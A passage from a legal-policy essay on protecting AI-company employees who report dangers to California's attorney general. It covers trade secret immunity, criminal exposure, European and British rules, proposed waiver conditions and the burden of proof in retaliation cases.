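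Many employees will want legal advice before they contact an official. The federal immunity covers disclosures to attorneys as well as to government officials, but California's general whistleblower statute may not. In *Anheuser-Busch v. Clark*, a trade secrets suit against a former employee, the court read the California statute as protecting disclosures to government agencies but not to the employee's own attorneys, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Second Shot at Anti-SLAPP Motion Fails in Trade Secrets Dispute* (2017).

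The word "solely" may be the statute's greatest risk to an employee who reports a violation, because she may also want to protect herself from being fired, negotiate a better exit or publish her account later. A company could argue that any of these is a second purpose. A judge might well disregard ordinary self-protection, but would be much less forgiving if the employee offered the same information to a competitor.

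The immunity also covers court filings. An employee may include a trade secret in a filing if she files it under seal, which keeps it out of the public record. This rule doesn't require a suspected violation of law, so if the company fires her for reporting a danger that broke no law, she can still use the confidential evidence in her retaliation case.

#### The employer's duty to give notice

Employers must describe the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs trade secrets or other confidential information, or refer the employee to a policy document on reporting suspected violations. This duty also applies to contracts with contractors and consultants, and covers contracts signed or updated since 11 May 2016. It should therefore apply to almost every such contract at a frontier developer.

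The penalty for failing to give notice is small. An employer that didn't notify an employee can still sue her under the federal act, recover its actual losses and obtain a court order against her. It can't recover attorney fees or exemplary damages, which punish deliberate wrongdoing.

#### Unlawful access and other claims

The immunity does not authorise otherwise illegal acts "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". An evaluator who shares a report she can open as part of her job is in a much better legal position than a colleague who borrows a password to read it.

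It is less clear whether the immunity covers copying. The law firm Pepper Hamilton (2019) asks whether it protects an employee for acquiring trade secrets as well as for disclosing them. The statute mentions only disclosure, which favours the employer. But an employee can hardly give an official a document without first making or keeping a copy, so if a court excluded all copying, the immunity would protect little beyond conversations.

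A company can also avoid the immunity by suing on claims outside trade secret law, such as breach of contract, breach of the duty of loyalty, or conversion, which means wrongly taking or keeping someone's property. California employees have some protection because the state's trade secret act generally displaces other non-contract claims based on the same misuse of information. A company could still sue for breach of contract or to recover a laptop.

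### Why the immunity doesn't cover lawful dangers

A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger under SB 53 without suspecting that anyone has broken the law. The federal immunity, which Congress wrote nine years before California passed SB 53, covers the same report only if she suspects a violation.

This mismatch can leave an employee protected against only one of two risks, being fired or being sued. Suppose a covered employee reports a danger that breaks no law and attaches a confidential test report. Section 1107.1 bars her company from firing her for the disclosure, but the federal immunity doesn't apply, so the company may be able to sue her. Now suppose an accountant at the same company attaches a confidential file to a report of illegal conduct. The immunity blocks a trade secret claim against her, but the trade secret exclusion in section 1102.5 may let the company fire her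 for breaching confidentiality. She could argue that a disclosure Congress has immunised doesn't breach confidentiality. A covered employee who reports a breach of SB 53's transparency rules has both kinds of protection.

The California legislature evidently expected covered employees to include trade secrets in their reports. Section 1107.1 has no trade secret exclusion like the one in section 1102.5, and SB 53's instructions to the attorney general on handling trade secrets in these reports would make little sense if employees weren't allowed to include them. But the legislature didn't include an express immunity, so an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law needs another defence.

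### Defences for an employee who reports a lawful danger

#### Suspecting a violation

The simplest solution is for the employee to identify a law that her company may be breaking. State laws count, so a suspected breach of SB 53 or California's Unfair Competition Law would be enough. The immunity doesn't expressly require her suspicion to be reasonable, but she must actually hold it. If her report is mostly about the danger and mentions the law only in passing, the company might argue that she didn't make it "solely" to report a suspected violation.

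An employee may also be able to rely on someone else's suspicion. The immunity covers disclosures made to investigate a suspected violation, and the statute doesn't specify who must suspect it. If the attorney general is already investigating a company and asks an employee for records, the employee can argue that she is helping to investigate a suspected violation even if she has no opinion on whether the company broke the law. This argument could help an OpenAI employee who answers Attorney General Bonta's request for information about the Hugging Face attack. It is much weaker for someone who warns the office about a danger unknown to it.

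#### California's exception for reports of improper activities

Section 3426.11 of California's Civil Code, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, gives no immunity to private persons who "report improper activities of a private business", though it mentions them and improper activities can include legal ones. The section mainly removes a legal privilege from people who deliberately disclose trade secrets to a competitor during an official proceeding. The words about improper activities only prevent "this section" from limiting anyone's capacity to report them, so an employee keeps whatever protection she already had.

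An employee who reports a critical risk to the state attorney general may already have some protection from California's litigation privilege. The Supreme Court of California explained in *Jacob B. v. County of Shasta* (2007) that the privilege generally protects people from tort liability for communications connected with a judicial proceeding. California courts have also applied it to reports that ask officials to investigate wrongdoing.

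But in *ITT Telecom Products Corp. v. Dooley* (Agliano, 1989), a California appeals court held that the privilege doesn't protect the voluntary disclosure of trade secrets in breach of a confidentiality contract. Gerald Dooley had left ITT and become a consultant, at $600 to $800 a day, for a customer in a dispute with ITT over a telephone system. The court weighed society's interest in accurate judicial proceedings against ITT's property and Dooley's written promise, and sided with ITT.

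An employee who reports to the attorney general could argue that her case is different. Nobody is paying her to help an opponent of the company, and the public has a stronger interest in a warning about mass casualties than in one customer's dispute. Agliano also noted that Dooley hadn't argued that his agreement was unenforceable because its object was illegal. A covered employee can make a similar argument, since section 1107.1 prohibits any agreement that prevents her report.

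Even if these arguments defeat a claim under California law, the company can sue under the federal act instead. Holland & Knight (2020) describes a case in which a court held that California's litigation privilege was no defence to a federal trade secret claim. The defendant also invoked the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which protects people who petition the government. The court refused to apply it because it comes mainly from antitrust law and courts had never extended it to trade secrets.

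#### Using SB 53's contract ban as a defence

SB 53's ban on contracts that silence employees is probably the best defence for a covered employee who reports a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law. If the company sues her for breaching a non-disclosure agreement by writing to the attorney general, it is trying to enforce the agreement in a way that section 1107.1(a) forbids. She can also argue that the lawsuit is retaliation.

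The same ban may defeat a trade secret claim. According to Digital Media Law Project's *Trade Secrets Law in California*, the state's trade secret act prohibits acquiring or disclosing secrets by improper means, including breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. An employee's duty usually comes from her job and her contract. If state law stops the company from applying that duty to reports to the attorney general, she can argue that her report didn't breach it. The federal act has a similar concept of duty, so she could make this argument in federal court too.

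The company would reply that Congress has already decided which confidential reports deserve immunity, and that a state can't add another for federal claims. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. The employee could point out that when Congress created the federal claim in 2016, it provided that the new provisions shouldn't be construed to preempt other laws. She also wouldn't be asking the court to expand the federal immunity, because her argument is about whether she had a duty of secrecy in the first place. This defence isn't secure, because SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026.

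#### The older public interest exception

Courts sometimes excused the disclosure of trade secrets before Congress created the immunity. In *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the Berkeley law professor Peter Menell describes a limited public policy privilege that depended on the nature of the information, the purpose of the disclosure and how the person got the information. The *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, an influential summary of American law, mentions public health and safety as a likely reason to recognise the privilege, so it could cover the disclosure of a danger that broke no law. But Menell explains that the privilege's scope was uncertain, and that Congress created the immunity largely because employees shouldn't have to risk relying on it.

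### Employees who took documents

Early decisions on the immunity suggest that judges pay close attention to how much an employee took and what they did with it. *Unum Group v. Loftus* (Hillman, 2016) was the first reported ruling. Timothy Loftus was a director at Unum, an insurance company. Unum's lawyers interviewed him during an internal investigation of its claims practices. Over the next eight days, security cameras recorded him leaving the office with boxes, a briefcase and shopping bags. He gave the documents to his attorney and refused to return them. Unum sued for trade secret theft and conversion.

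Loftus asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that he had disclosed the documents only to an attorney, to report and investigate violations of law. Judge Hillman refused. He treated the immunity as a defence that Loftus had to establish from the complaint and the few other sources a judge can consider at that stage. These sources didn't show which documents Loftus had taken, whether he had given all of them to his attorney, or whether he planned to use them for anything else. Hillman also thought it was unclear what violation Loftus suspected.

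He then ordered Loftus and his attorney to deliver the documents to the court by the next day, destroy all copies and give nothing to any third party without permission. He based this order on the conversion claim alone, so it didn't depend on whether the immunity applied. Hillman said Loftus could ask for the documents again if he sued Unum, but warned that Loftus might not be entitled to them.

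Menell strongly criticises the ruling. He argues that Congress meant to spare whistleblowers the cost of a lawsuit, and that an employee who swears that he gave documents only to an attorney to investigate wrongdoing should be released from the suit unless the company has concrete evidence to the contrary. He also points out that whistleblowers commonly consult an attorney before filing anything, and that the order presumably barred Loftus from giving the documents even to the government. Menell is persuasive about the immunity's purpose, but its text provides only that a person shall not be "held" liable and sets out no procedure for ending a case early. An employee might therefore have to defend herself for some time before the immunity protects her.

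The employee did better in *Christian v. Lannett*, a 2018 case in Pennsylvania. A manager sued her former employer for discrimination after it fired her, and the company counterclaimed that she had kept trade secrets on a work laptop and shown them to her attorney. She had also handed over more than 22,000 pages in the lawsuit. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* explains that the disclosure followed a court order and that the judge found it consistent with the immunity.

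The number of pages clearly didn't decide the case. Seyfarth Shaw's *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) contrasts the case with *Loftus*, where the judge couldn't tell what violation the employee was investigating, and concludes that the immunity is easier to invoke after the employee has sued. By then, the employee's complaint identifies the suspected violation, and the court controls who sees the documents. An AI employee who wants to warn the attorney general before a model's release won't have a lawsuit, but she could create a similar record by naming the suspected violation in a dated letter and listing exactly what she is sending.

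Large-scale copying is particularly risky in California. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers the state upheld a contract claim against an employee who had copied about 11 gigabytes of company data before bringing a fraud case on the government's behalf. The court left open whether public policy might excuse some breaches of confidentiality agreements. But it said that an employee would have to show why she reasonably needed to remove the documents, and that indiscriminate copying on this scale went too far. The case predates the federal immunity, but that immunity doesn't apply to contract claims.

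### Four ways to report the same danger

Suppose a covered employee at a large frontier developer runs tests suggesting that an unreleased model could help someone cause a pandemic. She reports this to the attorney general in confidence. The table compares her position across different kinds of evidence.

| What she provides | If she suspects a violation of law | If she reports only a danger |
|---|---|---|
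| An oral summary | The immunity should cover any trade secrets she mentions | SB 53 bars retaliation; the company could sue, but would struggle to prove a loss |
| One evaluation report that she uses in her job | Strong case for immunity, though the company may object to how she copied it | SB 53 bars retaliation; she would have to rely on untested defences to a trade secret claim |
| A bulk download of the team's files | Immunity doubtful for unrelated files; contract claims likely | Weak protection, since most of the files wouldn't help to show the danger |
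| The model's weights | Immunity very doubtful | Almost certainly no protection |

The oral summary is safest because she takes no company files. It may also be the least convincing, since the attorney general's office would have only her description of the test. Naming the evaluation report would help because the office could then demand it from the company.

A single report is better evidence and still easy to justify. The employee could strengthen her position by removing anything the attorney general's office doesn't need, such as training details, and by keeping the file off her personal accounts. If she emailed it to herself, the company could cite a policy breach and perhaps discipline her for it, claiming that this was unrelated to her warning.

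An employee who downloads files in bulk may not know what she has taken. The files might include customers' conversations, colleagues' personal information or security details unrelated to the model. Judge Hillman was troubled by a similar problem in *Loftus*, because Unum's documents probably contained customers' health information. Some employees copy everything because they fear the company will destroy evidence. They could instead tell the attorney general's office about that fear and ask it to order the company to preserve its records.

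A whistleblower almost never has a good reason to take a model's weights. Anyone who obtained them could run the model and, with enough computing power, remove its safeguards. By copying them to an unsecured device, she could help cause the catastrophe she wants to prevent. If officials need to test the model themselves, they can ask the company for supervised access.

### The developers' case for secrecy

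Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks. A company may spend years and enormous sums on a training method, and it can't undo the leak once a rival learns the method. American law treats trade secrets as property, a point Agliano relied on when he ruled against Dooley. Employees also move frequently between competing AI companies. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking confidential information about its Grok models as he prepared to join OpenAI.

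Foreign governments' interest in AI trade secrets makes disclosure riskier. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, with stealing files about the company's AI infrastructure while he secretly worked with companies in China. Developers argue that every additional copy of a sensitive file gives spies another target, and that a state office may be less secure than the company. They can also fairly say that an employee who misunderstands a test result could expose a valuable secret for nothing.

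Menell answers that a confidential report to an official is very different from publication. Officials have legal duties to protect trade secrets, and attorneys have duties of confidentiality to their clients. He argues that Congress could therefore encourage people to report wrongdoing without harming companies that have legitimate secrets. A trade secret normally keeps its legal protection after an official sees it in confidence. Li and Ding were accused of helping competitors, and a law that protects reports to the attorney general would give neither of them a defence.

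The reply is more convincing for oral warnings and single documents than for a large collection of files, because hackers can breach officials' systems and SB 53 lets officials forward covered employees' reports to other parts of government. Those risks are a reason to limit how much employees send and to give them a secure way to send it, but they don't justify suing an evaluator who gives the attorney general one test report because she reasonably believes that thousands of people could die.

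## When criminal penalties for disclosure should be waived

An employee who gives the attorney general a confidential file could, in theory, face prosecution as well as a lawsuit. Federal trade secret immunity removes part of that risk, but it covers only trade secret law and only reports of suspected violations. SB 53 restrains employers but exempts nobody from criminal liability. The case for a waiver, a rule exempting certain disclosures from prosecution, depends on which crimes an honest employee could commit. Her conduct is a poor match for federal trade secret theft but a fairly close match for a California law against taking computer data.

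### Offences that could apply

The table gives the usual maximum prison term for an individual's first offence. SB 53 provides no defence to any of these charges.

| Offence | Maximum term | Whom the intent requirement excludes | Does the federal immunity apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | 10 years | Anyone who doesn't intend an economic benefit for someone other than the owner | Yes, for reporting a suspected violation |
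| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | 15 years | Anyone who doesn't intend or know that a foreign government or its agent will benefit | Yes, on the same terms |
| Trade secret theft (California Penal Code 499c) | 3 years | Anyone who doesn't intend to withhold control of the secret from its owner or appropriate it for someone's use | Yes, on the same terms |
| Unauthorised computer access (18 U.S.C. 1030) | 1 year, or 5 if, for example, the information is worth over $5,000 | Anyone who gets in by accident | No |
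| Taking computer data (California Penal Code 502) | 3 years | Very few people, since knowing access is enough | No |
| Passing on national defence information (18 U.S.C. 793) | 10 years | Anyone who doesn't pass it on wilfully | No |
| Breaking export controls (50 U.S.C. 4819) | 20 years | Anyone who doesn't act wilfully | No |

To convict someone of federal trade secret theft under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, prosecutors must prove that she intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and that she intended or knew that this would injure the owner. An evaluator who sends the attorney general a test report may well know that it will hurt her company, but she isn't trying to make anyone money. Economic espionage, a separate offence, requires no economic motive, but it does require an intended foreign beneficiary, as the Congressional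 Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014) explains, and a California official isn't one.

California's trade secret theft offence has a looser test. Section 499c, as published by FindLaw, applies to someone who means to appropriate a secret "to his or her own use or to the use of another", and doesn't mention profit. It can cover an employee who copies a document she could open only because her employer trusted her. A prosecutor could argue that she appropriated the document for the attorney general's use. She could answer that the office examined it as evidence and that the company never lost control of its secret. The section rules out the defence that she meant to return the document.

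State prosecutors must still prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, including both intent and an act of misappropriation (California Court of Appeal, 2001). In *People v. Laiwala*, an appeals court reversed an engineer's conviction because prosecutors hadn't shown that the "master key" he took had economic value from being secret (Proskauer, 2004). An evaluation report that is embarrassing but useless to competitors could raise the same doubt. The offence can also be minor. In *People v. Pribich*, the jury treated the defendant's crime as petty theft, and the trial court put him on probation and ordered him to pay $400 in restitution (Boren, 1994).

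#### Copying files with a valid password

An employee who uses her own access is fairly safe under section 1030, the federal computer crime law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had used his valid login to search a licence plate database in return for money. The US Supreme Court held that he hadn't broken section 1030, because it punishes people for obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not for using permitted access for a bad reason. An evaluator who copies a report she can open for work should therefore be safe, even if company policy forbids copying. But the court left open whether a written policy alone can put a file off limits.

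California's section 502 is wider and punishes anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and takes or copies its data without permission. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), a federal appeals court held that this can include people with valid passwords, because the state offence is taking the data, not gaining access. The section exempts acts reasonably necessary to a person's assigned work, which clearly covers saving test results but probably doesn't cover copying them for the attorney general.

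She could argue that SB 53 gives her the permission her employer withheld, though that argument is untested. She could also argue that section 502 works as a trade secret law in her case, so the federal immunity applies. The Digital Media Law Project lists section 502 beside section 499c as a possible criminal penalty for stealing trade secrets. But section 502 protects all kinds of data, secret or not, so a court would probably reject the argument.

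#### Classified files, exports and secret recordings

An employee who works on a government contract may handle classified material, which a state attorney general generally has no authority to receive. Good motives are not a defence for disclosing it. Nuclear weapons information needs particular care because the Atomic Energy Act restricts data on weapon design even if a private person produced it. An evaluator who tests whether a model can help design a warhead should assume that a correct answer is dangerous to pass on.

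Export law is less of an obstacle, because an American employee who gives a file to an American official in Sacramento hasn't exported anything. But American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the attorney general's office would need to know whether any of its outside experts are foreign nationals.

Secret recording is a separate crime. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with illegally intercepting conversations by hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports that he denies stealing the company's trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. Neither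 side has presented the case as whistleblowing, but the same law would apply to an employee who hid a recorder to catch executives concealing a danger. California law is stricter and usually requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded, so an employee could commit a state offence by secretly recording her own meeting with a manager.

### No known prosecution of an AI whistleblower

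As of November 2026, no prosecutor is known to have charged an AI company's employee for giving safety information to a government. The defendant in the best-known AI trade secret prosecution, former Google engineer Linwei Ding, was pursuing his own business. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts each of trade secret theft and economic espionage. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he had uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal account and was founding an AI company in China.

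Even in that case, the intent requirement limited the prosecution. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that in August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but kept the theft counts. His order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the months he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. This focus on the defendant's intent at the time should help an employee who copies one report for an official and has no buyer in mind.

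Maximum terms are also a poor guide to likely sentences. Ding faced up to ten years on each theft count, but Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than 12 months. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* notes that this was still above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Safety researchers accused of mishandling information have lost their jobs, though none of the reports cited here mentions criminal charges. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. In autumn 2026 it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company cited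 policies on handling sensitive information and denied that the firings were about safety concerns. Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluation group investigating the Hugging Face attack. In an open letter described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

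The lack of prosecutions may partly reflect how few employees have sent documents to a government, so it doesn't show that a waiver is unnecessary. A lawyer advising an evaluator can tell her that prosecution is unlikely, but can't tell her that section 502 permits what she plans to do. A waiver would mostly change the advice that lawyers can give, rather than reduce the number of people in prison.

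### How far the immunity should go

Current federal law takes the narrowest position, excusing the disclosure of a trade secret only when the employee suspects a violation of law. This gives everyone an outside standard to point to, the law that the company may have broken. But two employees who send the same file to the same official can have different protection because only one of them suspected a violation.

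Congress could extend the immunity to reports of serious dangers that involve no violation of law. This would matter a great deal in civil cases but less in criminal ones, because federal trade secret theft already requires an economic motive. The main effect on criminal liability would be under section 499c, where the employee's intent can be disputed. Trade associations objected that SB 53's danger standard was too subjective, and they could object more forcefully here because a waiver takes power away from prosecutors as well as employers. But a confidential report to an official does limited harm even if the employee has misjudged the danger.

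Immunity for acquiring information would change the law more than immunity for disclosing it, because the federal rule in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* may not shield an employee from liability for copying a file even when it protects her disclosure. Companies can reasonably object that a broad right to acquire evidence would encourage people to search colleagues' folders for something alarming. Limiting the immunity to material the employee could already open for her work would meet most of that concern.

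Some information is too dangerous for any waiver of criminal penalties to cover. Model weights and working instructions for a weapon are the clearest cases. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect some disclosures to the public, but they would exclude classified information.

A blanket exception for "weapons information" or "national security" would go too far, because the gravest AI dangers involve weapons and national security. It could stop an evaluator from reporting that a model helps people make a pathogen. She needs to be able to report that the model gave correct instructions, how often it did, and how the team checked them, but she can leave out the instructions themselves. A national security exception should depend on whether a file is formally classified, not on how a company or prosecutor describes it. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording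 device in office denied bail* that prosecutors called Alfozan a danger to national security because of the allegations and his Saudi connections, although the only charge against him was interception.

### The European and British rules

Article 21 of the European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report a breach of certain EU laws from liability for the disclosure if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal the breach. It also protects them from liability for acquiring the information, unless the acquisition was a "self-standing criminal offence", in which case national criminal law applies.

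According to the directive's preamble, an employee keeps her immunity if she copies documents she may lawfully see, or takes them off the premises, even if her contract forbids it. She can also have immunity from civil and employment liability if she reads a colleague's emails or opens files she doesn't normally use. Prosecutors can still charge her for trespassing or hacking into a system.

Suppose an evaluator in Paris finds that her company is about to release a powerful model without addressing the help it can give users with pathogens. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, so she probably has a breach to report. She could copy the evaluation report from her own work folder and send it to the authorities. If she instead guessed a manager's password to get it, the directive would leave French law to determine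 her criminal liability for the hacking.

California couldn't get the same result just by adopting the text of Article 21. Under *Christensen*, copying data without permission can be a crime under section 502, even for someone with a valid password. Ordinary copying could therefore count as a self-standing offence, and Article 21's exception for such offences would then remove most of its protection. A California waiver would have to name section 502 and specify which copying it excuses.

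French law shows how to waive these penalties. Article 122-9 of the French Penal Code exempts whistleblowers from criminal liability for disclosing a legally protected secret if the disclosure is necessary and proportionate and follows the legal reporting procedure. Since 2022 it has also exempted whistleblowers who remove documents containing information they learned lawfully. France's definition of a whistleblower includes people who report a threat to the public interest, so the exemption can cover reports of dangers that break no law. It does not cover national defence secrets or people who receive direct payment for the report.

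The United Kingdom's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if no one has broken the law. But section 43B(3) withholds that protection if the worker commits an offence by making the disclosure, and the act gives no immunity from prosecution.

Denying whistleblower protection to workers whose disclosure is itself a crime does less harm in Britain than it would in California. English law has no general crime of stealing trade secrets, so a worker who reports one in confidence usually commits no offence. In California, the same rule would let a company defend a retaliation claim by arguing that its former employee was guilty of theft under section 499c of the Penal Code, even if no prosecutor had shown interest. The lack of criminal immunity would then harm whistleblowers far more than it does now.

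### Conditions for a waiver

Criminal law already has a general excuse for people who break the law to prevent something worse. To use the necessity defence in California, a defendant has to prove, among other things, that she acted in an emergency and had no adequate legal alternative. An evaluator would struggle to prove this three months before a release, when she could have telephoned the attorney general without taking anything. A statutory waiver could set conditions that she can check in advance:

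- **Recipient.** She gives the material to the attorney general, another official with relevant authority, or a lawyer advising her on the report.
- **Confidentiality.** She uses a secure method and gives no copy to the press, a competitor or an online archive.
- **Necessity.** She reasonably believes that the office needs this material to understand or verify the danger.
- **Belief.** She has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is real, even if she turns out to be wrong.
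- **Gravity.** The danger is one of death or serious injury to members of the public.
- **Manner of access.** She could already open the material for her work, and she didn't get around a technical barrier.

Necessity is the hardest of these to define. The test should be whether the employee reasonably thought that the attorney general's office couldn't get the material in time without her. A company would argue that copying is never necessary, because the attorney general can subpoena the original. That is often true, and it's a good reason to start with a phone call. But a subpoena takes time, a company can contest it, and officials may not act on an unsupported claim.

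For the gravity condition, New York's "substantial and specific danger" would suit a waiver better than SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. Using SB 53's threshold would let the same reports qualify under both rules, but an evaluator who can't estimate the number of victims would risk prosecution as well as her job if she guessed wrong. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests another standard, for whistleblowers in a hypothetical government-run project to build human-level AI. It would protect someone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The proposal concerns whistleblower protection in general rather than criminal immunity, but its standard is useful because it makes the employee consider what her own disclosure might cause.

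#### An evaluator with one report

Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model gives novices usable help with a pathogen. The release is two weeks away, her manager refuses to delay it, and she knows of no law the company is breaking. She downloads the 12-page evaluation report from her team's folder, removes the pathogen instructions and the details of how the company trained the model, and sends the rest through the attorney general's secure channel. She deletes her copy once the office confirms receipt.

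She meets every condition, and a waiver should clearly cover her. She suspects no violation, so the federal immunity does not protect her, and section 502 may apply to the download. Prosecuting her would serve little purpose, since the company still has its secret and the state has a warning it can check.

#### An engineer with the weights

Suppose an engineer on another team hears about the result and reasonably believes it. He uses a colleague's unlocked computer to download the model's weights and the whole evaluation folder. He gives everything to the attorney general but keeps a copy at home in case the office does nothing.

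His belief is as reasonable as the evaluator's and the danger is as grave, but he fails on access and necessity, and his copy at home creates a new risk. He should remain open to prosecution for taking and keeping the weights. Whether to protect his disclosure of the evaluation report is harder to decide. The European approach would separate the two acts and could give him immunity for disclosing the report but not for breaking into the system. That seems better than removing all protection, because it gives him a reason to hand over the useful evidence and return the rest. A judge could also reduce his sentence because of his motive.

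Accidental access falls somewhere in between. Wang, one of the dismissed OpenAI researchers, says that the company gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting and that she later opened a confidential message by mistake, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*. If another employee opened a message that way and it revealed a hidden danger, she could report what she had read, because she wouldn't have defeated a barrier. If she then searched the rest of the mailbox, the waiver wouldn't cover what she found.

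### Pretext and honest mistakes

A thief could invent a safety concern after the company catches him. To make this difficult, a waiver could apply only to someone who contacts the attorney general before learning that the company is investigating her, or who can show from dated records that she was already preparing to do so. Engineers such as Ding, who stored files for their own use and sent nothing to an official, would not meet these conditions. Proskauer's *People v. Farell* (2002) describes an engineer who printed confidential chip designs on his last day at work. Investigators found the evidence when they searched his home a few days later. He couldn't have met the conditions by announcing a safety concern during the search.

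Mixed motives are harder to handle because the word "solely" in the federal immunity leaves room for arguments about an employee's other reasons for reporting. A waiver could drop that word and depend instead on what she took and where she sent it, which are easier to prove than her motives. The French rule has a narrower exclusion, covering only people who receive direct payment, but that is difficult to apply in a country that pays rewards to some whistleblowers.

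Experts often disagree about new AI risks, so some employees will be wrong. Employees couldn't rely on a waiver that covered only warnings that proved correct, because they couldn't know beforehand whether theirs would. The belief condition should depend on what a reasonable person with the employee's training would have concluded from the results she had. It shouldn't require her to rule out every safeguard that another team may have built. But she shouldn't qualify if she ignored an obvious explanation, such as a known fault in the test.

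In *Loftus*, the judge put the burden of proof on the employee. In a criminal case, a fairer rule would require an employee to produce some evidence that she met each condition, and then require the prosecution to disprove at least one beyond a reasonable doubt. She would still face the stress of a charge, so a waiver should also let her ask a judge to decide before trial whether it applies.

### What a state can and can't waive

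California can't waive federal criminal penalties. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and the US Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) that federal drug law applies even to people who use cannabis with their state's permission. A federal prosecutor could therefore charge an employee for a disclosure that California had expressly allowed. California's attorney general could decline to assist the prosecution but couldn't stop it.

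An employee who avoids conviction under federal law can still be prosecuted under state law, and vice versa. Sergey Aleynikov copied trading software from Goldman Sachs before he left the bank in 2009. A federal appeals court overturned his convictions in 2012, and Manhattan's district attorney then charged him under New York law. In 2018, the state's highest court upheld his conviction for unlawful use of secret scientific material. He was not a whistleblower, but his case shows why a waiver limited to either federal or state offences would leave a gap. Congress can avoid this by covering state offences in the same provision, as it did for trade secret law in 2016.

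A state can sometimes limit federal prosecutors indirectly. In *Murphy v. Waterfront Commission* (1964), the Supreme Court held that they can't use testimony that a state compelled under a grant of immunity, or evidence derived from it. That could help an employee whom California granted immunity and ordered to testify. It wouldn't help an employee who volunteered a report, and prosecutors could still use evidence from an independent source, such as the company's download logs.

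Even so, a state waiver could close much of the gap. An evaluator who copies one report that she is authorized to open and gives it to the attorney general faces little risk of federal prosecution for trade secret theft, because she has no economic motive, or for computer crime, after *Van Buren*. She is mainly exposed under sections 499c and 502 of the California Penal Code, which the state legislature can amend. It has made similar exceptions before. The state's law against secret recording lets a person record a conversation to gather evidence that she reasonably believes relates to certain crimes by another participant, including bribery and violent felonies.

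Congress would have to extend the federal immunity to reports of serious dangers and to copying by people with permitted access. Gitau and colleagues propose prison terms for managers who retaliate against whistleblowers, but none of their amendments to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect whistleblowers from prosecution. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under section 1030, the federal computer crime law, and it could adopt a similar policy for confidential safety reports without waiting for Congress. A later administration could withdraw that policy, so it would reassure employees less than a statute. Neither such a policy nor a California law would let an employee give the attorney general classified files.

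## Proving retaliation, and what protection and rewards achieve

Companies rarely admit that they fired someone for talking to the government. They give another reason, such as poor performance or a breach of security policy, and a retaliation case usually depends on whether a court accepts that reason. California law favours employees more than most states' laws do. An employee there has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company then has to prove that it would have fired her anyway.

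### What each side has to prove

Section 1107.1(g) of the Labor Code, in AGORA's copy of SB 53, divides the burden of proof into two steps. The employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that retaliation for her report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. It doesn't have to be the main reason.

If she succeeds, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had never reported anything. California judges tell juries that this standard means "highly probable".

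The legislature copied the rule almost word for word from section 1102.6, which applies to claims under the general whistleblower statute. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court explained how that section works. Wallen Lawson, who handled PPG's paint products in Lowe's stores, said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. Lawson complained to the company's ethics hotline and refused to take part. PPG later fired him, citing his failure to meet sales goals.

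A federal judge ruled for PPG without a trial, using a test from discrimination law called *McDonnell Douglas*. Under that test, the employer only has to offer a legitimate reason, and the employee must then prove that the reason is a pretext. The California Supreme Court unanimously held that section 1102.6 applies instead. So Lawson could win even if he had missed his sales goals, as long as his complaints also contributed to the dismissal and PPG couldn't prove that it would have fired him anyway. A court would need a good reason to read the nearly identical words in SB 53 differently, although the ruling doesn't directly interpret that law.

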